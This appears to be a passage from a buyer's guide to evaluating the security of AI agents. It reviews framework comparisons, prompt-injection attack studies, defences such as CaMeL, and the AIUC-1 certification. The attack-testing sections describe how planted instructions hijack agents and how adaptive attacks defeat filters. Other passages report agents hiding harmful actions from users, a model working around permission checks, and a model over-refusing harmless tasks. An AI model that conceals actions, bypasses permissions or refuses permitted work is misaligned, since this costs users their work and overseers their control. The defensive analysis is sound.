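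The mapping is also incomplete. The May 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Arora and Hastings' table leaves out four of them, including the only two that are specific to AI, though MITRE may have added some of the four after they wrote it. According to MITRE's *ATLAS*, one of the two AI-specific tactics, "AI Model Access", covers attempts to gain some level of access to a model. This is the first step in most attacks on the refund agent, and an attacker only has to email the shop to do it.

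A crosswalk is a table that maps the items of one framework to those of another. Vendors like crosswalks because a page of ticks looks like a list of passed tests. But a filled cell, like the phrase "maps to", normally means only that two items share a subject. Suppose three vendors each write "input filter" next to "prompt injection". Their cells look identical, even though the first vendor's filter is off by default, the second's stops 40 of a buyer's 200 test emails, and the third's stops 198.

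The wording of an entry in a comparison table can make a framework's coverage sound stronger than it is. Chang, Anderson and colleagues, announcing Cisco's contribution to the AIUC-1 certification scheme, describe direct prompt injection as "actively mitigated" by three of the scheme's requirements. One of these requires third-party testing for such attacks, which can reveal a weakness but doesn't remove it.

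Crosswalks become even less informative when people link them together. According to a February 2026 press release from Cisco, its AI Defense product already mapped to frameworks from NIST, OWASP and MITRE, and an update added a mapping to Cisco's own framework. That framework also maps to the other three. A salesperson could follow these links to produce an impressive list of names, although none of the links involves a test. A mapping to the seller's own framework adds particularly little, since the same company created both the product and the framework.

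Crosswalks save work. If a buyer has already asked a vendor about OWASP's ten risks, a good crosswalk shows which of NIST's outcomes those answers also address. Crosswalks can also reveal gaps. An empty cell is often more informative than a filled one because the vendor is admitting that it offers nothing on that subject. For the filled cells that matter most, the buyer should ask for the control's name, settings and latest test results.

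### Comparisons by the competitors

Cisco's report includes a table that compares its framework with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's lists and guidelines from the AI industry. The table's seven rows include "content safety", "multi-modal" (covering images and sound as well as text) and "unified integration". Cisco gives its own framework a "Yes" in every row and gives none of the others more than one.

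The result follows largely from the choice of rows. Most of them match Cisco's own design goals, so rival frameworks lose marks for goals they weren't designed to meet. OWASP gets only a "Partial" for agents and tools, even though it had just published a list devoted to agents. Cisco gets a "Yes", although Chang and colleagues were still preparing their list of threats to agents. They also criticise OWASP's lists as difficult to turn into controls, but their own mapping to controls was unfinished. If the table had a row for "suggests safeguards for every risk", OWASP's list for agents would get a "Yes" and Cisco's framework would get a "Partial" at best.

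Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is more open about the weaknesses of its work. Its ARC Framework starts from an agent's capabilities, such as using the internet or running code, and links each one to risks and controls. An organisation then rates the likelihood and impact of each risk to decide which controls it needs. For the refund agent, the shop would start with the ability to make payments.

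GovTech's *Comparison to other frameworks* sets ARC beside NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act, Google's SAIF 2.0, OWASP's guidance for agents, MAESTRO and an academic proposal called Dimensional Governance. The row on evidence is the most useful for a buyer. GovTech found no formal studies of effectiveness for most of the six and only limited validation for MAESTRO. It also says ARC "lacks formal empirical evaluation or operational data from deployed systems".

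That admission makes the rest of the page easier to trust, but GovTech still has a stake in the comparison. It recommends ARC as a practical starting point and explains how well it combines with several others. At least one description on the page is also wrong or oversimplified. It gives MAESTRO model, agent and application layers, whereas Huang's original has seven layers. Buyers should check any cell they want to rely on against the framework itself.

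### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together, and scores 16 frameworks from 1 to 3 on how well they deal with each threat. It responds to NIST's request for information on agent security.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the Top 10 for agents, came first overall. Its average score was 1.798, and its coverage was 65.3%. Only 28 threats received a 3. These figures fit together if 98 threats received a 2, the other 67 received a 1, and "coverage" means a score of at least 2:

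(28 × 3 + 98 × 2 + 67 × 1) / 193 ≈ 1.798

(28 + 98) / 193 ≈ 65.3%

The study then combines the two results into one score between 0 and 1. The average counts for 60%, after conversion to a scale that starts at 0, and coverage counts for 40%:

0.6 × (0.798 / 2) + 0.4 × 0.653 ≈ 0.50

Both parts of the formula use the same 193 scores, so it counts them twice. In effect, a threat that scores 3 earns a full point and a threat that scores 2 earns 0.7. This favors frameworks that address many threats only in part. If a 2 earned half a point, OWASP's result would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. If only a 3 counted, it would be about 0.15. None of these weightings is obviously right, so small differences between frameworks in such a ranking don't mean much.

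The abstract also appears to contradict itself. It reports that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category", although OWASP covers 65.3% of the threats overall. If OWASP covered no more than half of the threats in each of the nine categories, it couldn't cover more than half of the total. The statements could both be true if "majority coverage" refers only to scores of 3, but otherwise one of them is wrong.

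The list of threats has weaknesses too. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model produce about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems. According to the abstract, domain experts validated the results, but the method section describes an initial review by one person with an agentic AI certificate from NVIDIA. One of the ten parts of the technical description is about NVIDIA's software. The literature survey for each threat was unfinished when the study appeared.

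Some entries overlap, with at least two describing coding suggestions that run tools without the user noticing. Others contain precise figures that look like data. One such figure, 8,100 of 45,000 weekly customer contacts being passed repeatedly between departments, comes from an illustrative scenario rather than measurements from a named company.

The ranking is also a poor guide to buying the refund agent. The researchers told the AI model to explain how each threat differs from the known risks to a single AI system. That suits a study of multi-agent systems, but it means a framework with excellent advice on ordinary prompt injection may get little credit for it. The order also changes with the stage of a project. OWASP ranks first for design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office ranks first for development and operation.

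Even with a perfect list of threats, the scores would measure what the frameworks contain, not how well they protect agents that follow them. A long document that mentions every threat could score higher than a short one with three safeguards that work.

The study does help show where frameworks are weakest. The lowest average, 1.231, was for "non-determinism", the tendency of agents to act differently when given the same task. Data leakage was next, at 1.340. These averages cover all 16 frameworks, so they depend less on any one score, but they still depend on the quality of the list. They suggest a buyer should test the refund agent repeatedly and look closely at what it can reveal, because a framework may offer little help with either.

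Buyers can also turn individual threats into tests. One entry describes approval requests that go through automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could request a large refund late on Friday, and a two-hour deadline would pass before the clerk returned on Monday. The shop can check this in an afternoon by requesting a $201 refund on a test order, letting the deadline pass and seeing whether the payment service pays.

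### What agent developers disclose

Comparing frameworks reveals little about the agents on sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, compiles public information about 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

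Developers may do much more testing than they publish, and some will have released results since the researchers collected their data. But a buyer can't give a vendor credit for tests that nobody outside the company has seen. An agent with no published outside testing starts at level 0 on the scale for independent validation, however many frameworks its developer cites.

The index also suggests a first question for a vendor: "Did you test this agent, or only the model inside it?" A model that refuses to write malware may still pay a fraudulent refund when someone connects it to a payment service.

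### Signs of promotion

A framework can be useful and also serve as advertising. Several signs suggest that a document is there partly to sell something:

- **The author wins its own comparison.** Cisco chose the rows of its table, filled in the answers and came first in all of them.
- **The framework and the product share a page.** Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* appears under the heading "Cisco AI Defense", with links to the company's product pages.
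- **An educational site leads to a sales form.** At least one "knowledge hub" about agent security takes readers to a vendor's form for booking a demonstration.
- **A respected name appears on text that nobody has officially reviewed.** Some AI-assisted notes under the Cloud Security Alliance's name carry a notice that they had no official review. A vendor that quotes one may leave the notice out.
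- **The claims go further than the contents.** Chang and colleagues call Cisco's framework "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date", in the same report that promises to add an agentic taxonomy later.
- **The author treats being cited as proof.** AWS points out that OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, refer to its earlier matrix for generative AI. One of the two people who wrote AWS's post helps to run the coalition and sits on a review board at OWASP, so these aren't entirely independent endorsements.

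None of this makes the advice wrong. Google's spending rule would work just as well if it came from an organization with nothing to sell. One way to tell advice from advertising is to remove the vendor's name from each requirement and ask whether a competitor's product could meet it. "The payment service rejects any refund above $200" passes this test, and the shop can put it in a contract with any vendor. "The agent runs behind our security platform" fails because it names a product to buy without stating what the product should prevent.

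## Attack experiments: whether recommended defences hold

Attack experiments can show whether the safeguards that many frameworks recommend work, by counting how often attempts to break an agent succeed. Filters and model training stop most familiar attacks but often fail against an attacker who studies these defences. Fixed limits outside the model hold up better, although they restrict the damage rather than prevent every attack. The newest models resist planted instructions much better than those of 2025, and some have passed whole sets of tests without a failure, but a buyer still needs to know what those tests contained.

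### How an attack test works

The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as answering a customer's email, and plants an instruction in something the agent will read. The tester also chooses a goal for the attacker and decides in advance what will count as success. For the refund agent, the goal might be a refund on an order that doesn't qualify, and success might be a payment recorded in the payment service's log. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal.

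Researchers often use AgentDojo, a free set of tests from ETH Zurich. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat system, with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for attackers.

How a study defines a successful attack can change its results a lot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about 53% of those cases also passed the second check, so its published rate was 8.5%. The higher figure is the relevant one for the shop, because it loses $200 whether or not the agent mentions it. Concealment still matters, since a clerk who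 sees a normal reply is unlikely to investigate.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or revises with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, NIST's AI standards centre, shows how much more often such attacks can succeed. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. When they tried these attacks on office tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's system.

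The model is long out of date, but both tests used it. A buyer who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated the risk.

The competition was much larger. Gray Swan, a security company, hosted it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once.

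Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference, so a buyer should ask which model an agent uses. However, these rates are shares of attempts. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either 0.5% or 35%. Attacks also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, against the strongest models as well as the weakest.

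Dziemian and colleagues later tried a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A vendor that tests its agent only with attacks that fooled a weak model is therefore using an easy test.

The competition has some limits as evidence. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. They also spread their effort unevenly. Developers of several of the models helped design the scenarios and write the paper, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Buyers can use the rates to compare models under attack, but only records of real incidents could show how often criminals succeed.

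Published defences have done worse than their developers expected. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of these, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers used programs that propose an attack, observe the response and try again, and also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The table gives their results for defences against prompt injection.

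| Type of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell where it came from, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the outside text | Above 95% for both |
| Training the model to resist | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
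| A hidden check that attackers aren't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had kept the attack success rate as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's reported rate had been 2%. Keeping MELON secret from attackers gave some protection, but far too little.

The table shouldn't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them in different ways. They also gave the attacker a large computing budget and many retries, so a 95% attack success rate doesn't mean that 95 of 100 ordinary attack emails would succeed. They still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to add and they block unsophisticated attacks. A refund agent with a filter is probably safer than one without, but the filter isn't a good reason for the shop to raise the refund limit.

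### Results for current models

In that study, people found successful attacks in every one of a selected group of scenarios, compared with 69% for a program. By July 2026, a program had done better than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model the company trained to attack other models. On a copy of the competition's scenarios, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84%, compared with 13% for people. Dziemian and colleagues had called their rates an upper bound for this kind of attack, because the participants knew so much. GPT-Red's result suggests that a better attacker can exceed those rates.

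OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which resists attacks far better, though how much better depends on whether the attack is direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the instructions are in the message sent to the model, whereas in an indirect attack they are in material that the agent reads. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% and 97.13% resistance, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. A refund agent reads customers' emails, so a vendor that quotes 99.99% for one is probably citing the direct-attack result when the indirect one applies.

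Anthropic's results also vary with the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports attack success rates from 0% to 78.6%, depending on what the agent was doing and how many attempts the attacker had. For Opus 4.8, another VentureBeat article reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with extra safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

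These figures are useful because they are absolute. VentureBeat found that Google had published only relative improvements for Gemini 3. A relative claim such as "half as many successful attacks" could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%.

An agent can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to others, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the agent in "auto mode", in which it works without asking a person to approve each step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described a type of attack that he doubted auto mode could catch. Later that month, the security researcher Rehberger published a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that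 worked in more than half of a small number of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Both results can be correct, because the 72 scenarios in the first test may not have included anything like Rehberger's attack.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security company, PromptArmor benefits from alarming results, just as model developers benefit from reassuring ones. A buyer can reasonably conclude that a current model is much harder to hijack than one from 2025, but not that it is safe to connect to a payment account with no spending limit.

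### The arithmetic of test results

Suppose a vendor sends the refund agent 5,000 attack emails and none succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^5000. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)^5000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 5,000 = 0.06%

The buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.06%, using the same 3/*n* rule as in the shop's test with 200 emails. This figure again covers only attacks like those tested, so it wouldn't have helped anyone anticipate Rehberger's.

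A low attack success rate can still be a problem if attackers can easily try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Above 99.9% |

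An attacker can send a thousand emails for almost nothing. Even after 5,000 tests with no successful attack, the buyer can't rule out a 45% chance that at least one of those emails will get a refund.

But real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The likely reason for the gap is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Similarly, when CAISI tried five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have brought it to nearly 100%. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed.

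The same problem affects tests in which no attack succeeded. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 3/720, or 0.4%. If repeating a scenario adds little information, the limit is closer to 3/72, or 4.2%. For the 129 browser scenarios, the limit is 2.3%. A buyer should use the number of different scenarios unless the vendor can justify counting every attempt.

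A large test in which a few attacks succeed can be stronger evidence for a defence than a small test in which none do. Three successful attacks in 1,000 independent attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%, while none in 200 is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%.

Averages also hide differences in harm. CAISI's 57% average covers attacks as minor as sending a stranger a harmless email and as serious as running a malicious program. The shop should ask for the success rate of the attack it fears most, which is probably one that obtains an undeserved refund.

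### Limits built into the design

A filter or a better-trained model makes attacks less likely to succeed, while a spending limit in the payment service reduces the loss when they do. Suppose an attacker sends the shop 100 emails a day, each asking for $200, and 1% succeed. The average loss is $200 a day. If the attacker then finds a method that works half the time, the average rises to $10,000 a day. If the payment service refuses to pay more than $1,000 a day in total, the daily loss can't exceed that, whatever the attacker learns about the model.

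This works only if the agent can't change or avoid the limit. Anthropic's system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks to finish a user's task. No attacker was involved. The limit therefore belongs in a system the agent has no permission to alter.

A limit can also work as designed and still be useless. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed. It also ordered a new item worth more than $100, offered it for $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. The system enforced the minimum price, but that minimum was far too low, and no limit prevented the cancellation. The shop should set a sensible limit for every harmful action its agent could take, including changes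 to addresses and orders.

CaMeL, a design by researchers including several at Google, restricts how outside text can affect an agent's plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it uses two language models. The first receives only trusted instructions and writes a short program for the task before the agent reads any outside text. The second reads the outside text but has no tools. For the refund agent, the program might find the order number in the email, check warehouse records to see whether the goods came back, pay the refund if they did, and reply. An email that demands refunds on every earlier order can't add those refunds to the program.

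The email can still influence the steps already in the program. If the program trusted the customer's word that the coat came back, the customer could get a refund by lying. The program therefore still needs to check with the warehouse, even with CaMeL.

The researchers also found that CaMeL can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent is secure alone. One agent treats some text as untrusted data but includes it in a message to a second agent, which treats the whole message as instructions. Their version, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and data apart when agents communicate. They tested both versions with five models, running 949 attacks on each model in each set-up, and measured usefulness on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks.

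| Measure | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate for GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average change in the share of ordinary tasks completed | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| The same for the two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | About −14 points |

This is a large gain in security, but it makes the agent considerably less useful, mostly because CaMeL fixes the plan in advance. A customer might write about a refund and mention halfway through that the parcel went to the wrong address. An ordinary agent could look into the address, but an agent with CaMeL could do so only if its program allowed for that. For a narrow job like refunds, the shop might accept this limit and pass unusual emails to a clerk.

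The zero needs the same caution as any other. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL either, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, because the model that writes the plan never receives the attacker's text. Software has to keep the two apart, however, and the researchers acknowledge that the current version misses some indirect links between them. Multi-CaMeL is at level 0 for independent validation because the team tested its own improvement and included one of CaMeL's inventors. The code is public, though, so outsiders can rerun the tests.

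Human approval, which many frameworks recommend, may be a weaker defence than it seems. Willison describes a study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its software outperforms people, and approving a stream of coding commands is different from approving a few large refunds a day. The shop can test its own clerks by adding fraudulent test claims to the approval queue.

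### What a testable requirement must specify

The claim "the agent resists prompt injection" is only at level 2 for testability. The experiments show which details a buyer must add, because each one can change whether the claim holds.

| Detail | Evidence that it matters | Possible wording for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it | "The tester has the agent's prompt, its list of tools and a description of every filter." |
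| Number of attempts | Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred | "The tester tries 40 scenarios up to 25 times each and may revise the attack after every failure." |
| Product version | Gray Swan's rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | "The test covers version 4.2 with the shop's own prompt, tools and limits. A change of model requires a new test." |
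| Success criterion | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 16% or 8.5%, depending on whether concealment counted | "An attack succeeds if the payment service's log shows any payment on a test order that doesn't qualify." |
| Usefulness retained | CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 points on average | "With the same settings, the agent handles at least 95 of 100 ordinary emails correctly." |

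The last row is necessary because an agent that refuses every request would pass any attack test. In the CaMeL study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. It cannot have refused that many in every set-up, because it completed 69.1% of the tasks without CaMeL. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks and became too cautious.

The shop also needs a pass mark, such as no successes in any of the 40 scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean result would put the attacker's success rate below 7.5% in similar scenarios. This limit is higher than the 1.5% from the 200 emails, but it applies to a much stronger attacker. The two tests measure different things, so the shop should run both. If the agent fails, the shop can lower the refund limit or send more cases to a clerk, then test again. Certification schemes such as AIUC-1 also run attack tests, and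 a buyer can ask for the same five details about their results.

### When vendors train for the test

Once a test is public, vendors can train their agents to pass it, and a good score may become weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. OpenAI reports that its latest models score above 97% on several of its own tests for indirect attacks, so those tests are no longer very informative.

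One solution is to publish the test's rules but keep the attacks secret. CAISI tried its new attacks on tasks it had held back, and Trajectory Labs used scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Gray Swan released the software for its competition but few of the successful attacks, and it plans new scenarios for each round. The shop's contract can state all five details in advance, and the tester can write new emails for each test.

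Outsiders can't repeat a test they can't see, so an independent laboratory's secret test stays at level 2 for independent validation. The laboratory could reach level 3 by publishing the whole test once it has written new emails for the next one.

Training a model against attacks is legitimate if the protection carries over to attacks it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6's improvement in settings it had kept out of training, which is a reasonable check, but the attacker was still GPT-Red. A buyer should give more weight to a new attack by someone outside OpenAI.

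The objection hardly applies to fixed limits. If the vendor knows that the shop will request a $201 refund, the only honest way to prepare is to make the payment service reject refunds above $200. A dishonest vendor could block only that exact amount, so the technician should also try $250, $2,000 and a few amounts chosen on the day.

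## Audits and certificates for agents

Few buyers can run a full attack test on every agent they consider, so many rely on a certificate or an auditor's report. The main certificate written for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in 2025. It is stronger evidence than a review of documents because it includes attacks on the agent itself. However, AIUC writes the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and earns money from insuring certified agents. A certificate also covers only the version of the agent examined, which may not be the one on sale.

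### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the text of the standard's requirements. The company sent it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That month, 51 requirements were in force across six domains: data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2).

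A certified vendor hasn't necessarily met all 51 requirements. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do, how it works and where the vendor deploys it. Some are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review and letting people intervene while the agent works. Each requirement also separates what a vendor should do from what it may do. Two certified refund agents could therefore have quite different safeguards, so a buyer needs the list of requirements and controls that the vendor actually met.

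The evidence also varies in strength. The two societal requirements, which cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, rest mainly on test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a vendor can meet them with another company's documents. The requirements on tool use need tests of the vendor's own agent.

One security requirement is that vendors limit what they publish about their models, settings and performance. A vendor could use this as an excuse to withhold details that a buyer needs, although it could still share them under a confidentiality agreement, as with a threat model.

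### The evidence for a refund agent

Vendors must prevent unauthorised tool calls (requirement D003) and have outside experts test this at least every three months (D004). AIUC illustrates both requirements with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The first two columns below follow that example, and the others apply it to the online shop.

| Code | Evidence AIUC lists | What the shop's vendor might show | What the text leaves open |
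|---|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that authorise tools and validate their use | The agent can call only the order lookup and the refund tool | Which tools the agent should have |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | $200 per refund and $1,000 a day | The size of the limits |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log of every refund, with its order number | How long to keep the log |
| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval for sensitive actions | A clerk approves anything above $200 | Whether to require approval at all |
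| D004.1 | A test that attempts unauthorised actions | The results of attempts to obtain refunds on test orders that don't qualify | The number of attempts and the pass mark |

An auditor can check the first three rows by looking at settings and logs. But human approval is supplemental, so a certified agent could pay refunds without a clerk seeing any of them. A limit of $20,000 per refund might also satisfy D003.2. These requirements are at level 2 for testability because the assessor or the vendor still has to choose the numbers.

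AIUC recommends that the final report on such an agent record the acceptance criteria, the failures, the repairs and the remaining risk. It leaves the organisation using the agent to decide whether that risk is acceptable. A shop that receives only a certificate can't make that decision, so it should ask for the report as well.

### How a vendor gets certified

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the audit firm that was the first to offer AIUC-1 audits, says the process typically takes four to eight weeks. Together with AIUC's own account, it gives these steps:

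1. The vendor and the assessors decide which agents to include. Companies with several usually start with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's team compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and looks for gaps.
3. The same team works with the vendor to close the gaps.
4. AIUC attacks the agent, looking for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
5. An outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the vendor meets the standard.
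6. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described the certificate's price and terms in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, who disclosed that he had invested in the company. The vendor pays a yearly fee of five or six figures, depending on the product. The certificate lasts a year, and the vendor must have the agent retested every quarter. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate remains valid only if these tests take place.

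AIUC's published requirements don't specify how many attacks the agent faces or how many it may fail. Schellman mentions "thousands" of scenarios, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulations. Mindgard, which sells attack testing, cautions in *AIUC-1 Explained* that these simulations cover categories of attack with many versions of each, rather than 5,000 different techniques.

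For the shop, the number of scenarios that involve payments matters more than the total, because most of the 5,000 might have tried to make the agent say something offensive or invent a fact. If 100 involve payments and none of those obtains a refund, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the success rate of similar attacks, rather than the 0.06% that 5,000 failed attempts would give.

Kvist acknowledged that there is no neat rule for when to stop testing. AIUC runs several rounds, weighs the cost against the extra confidence, and adds attacks from new incidents and research each quarter. That is a reasonable way to test, but without a published pass mark, a buyer can't tell from a certificate whether the agent resisted every attack or only most of them.

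It is also unclear what happens after a failed retest. Mindgard found no published procedure or grace period. A shop whose contract requires certification should therefore require the vendor to report any failed retest within a few days, whether or not AIUC withdraws the certificate.

### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC and the auditor divide the work. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes a detailed report. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, settings and logs. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* confirms that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which makes the final decision on whether to issue a certificate. AIUC's own account contradicts Mindgard's claim that the auditor performs the attack tests.

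Secondary sources also disagree about who accredits the auditors. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". ANAB is a US accreditation body independent of AIUC, so its approval would be significant. However, Schellman's announcement says that ANAB accredited the company for ISO/IEC 42001, a different standard, and that Schellman is an "authorized" auditor for AIUC-1. AIUC itself grants that authorisation.

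AIUC appears to vet the audit firms that apply to it. Sensiba has only provisional accreditation until it completes a "witness audit", in which the accrediting body observes the auditor at work. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other firms in the programme. These are established firms with reputations to protect, but no outside body checks whether AIUC supervises them well.

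BSI, the British standards and certification company, has a narrower role than the title of its page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, suggests. According to the page, BSI delivers the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and controls. The page also advertises accreditations from ANAB, the UK's UKAS and the Dutch RvA. All three are for certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2026). They are good evidence that BSI knows how to run an audit, but none of the three bodies has vouched for its AIUC-1 work.

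Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC has partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports. The two announced a joint certification in October and described it as an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. A buyer offered one of these certificates should find out whether the AICPA supervises the auditors and whether AIUC still runs the attack tests. Outside supervision of the auditors would help, but it wouldn't make the tests independent of AIUC.

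### The dispute over AIUC's independence

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, examines these arrangements in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to hire, and auditors compete for repeat business, which gives them a reason not to look too closely. But Zeltser is most concerned about AIUC's position, because it profits from both the certificate and the insurance that the certificate makes possible. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who thinks this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

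If AIUC is strict, it risks losing certification fees and potential insurance customers. It has another conflict of interest because it also helps clients close gaps. When its testers attack an agent, they are partly judging their own company's advice. Schellman, by contrast, stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant.

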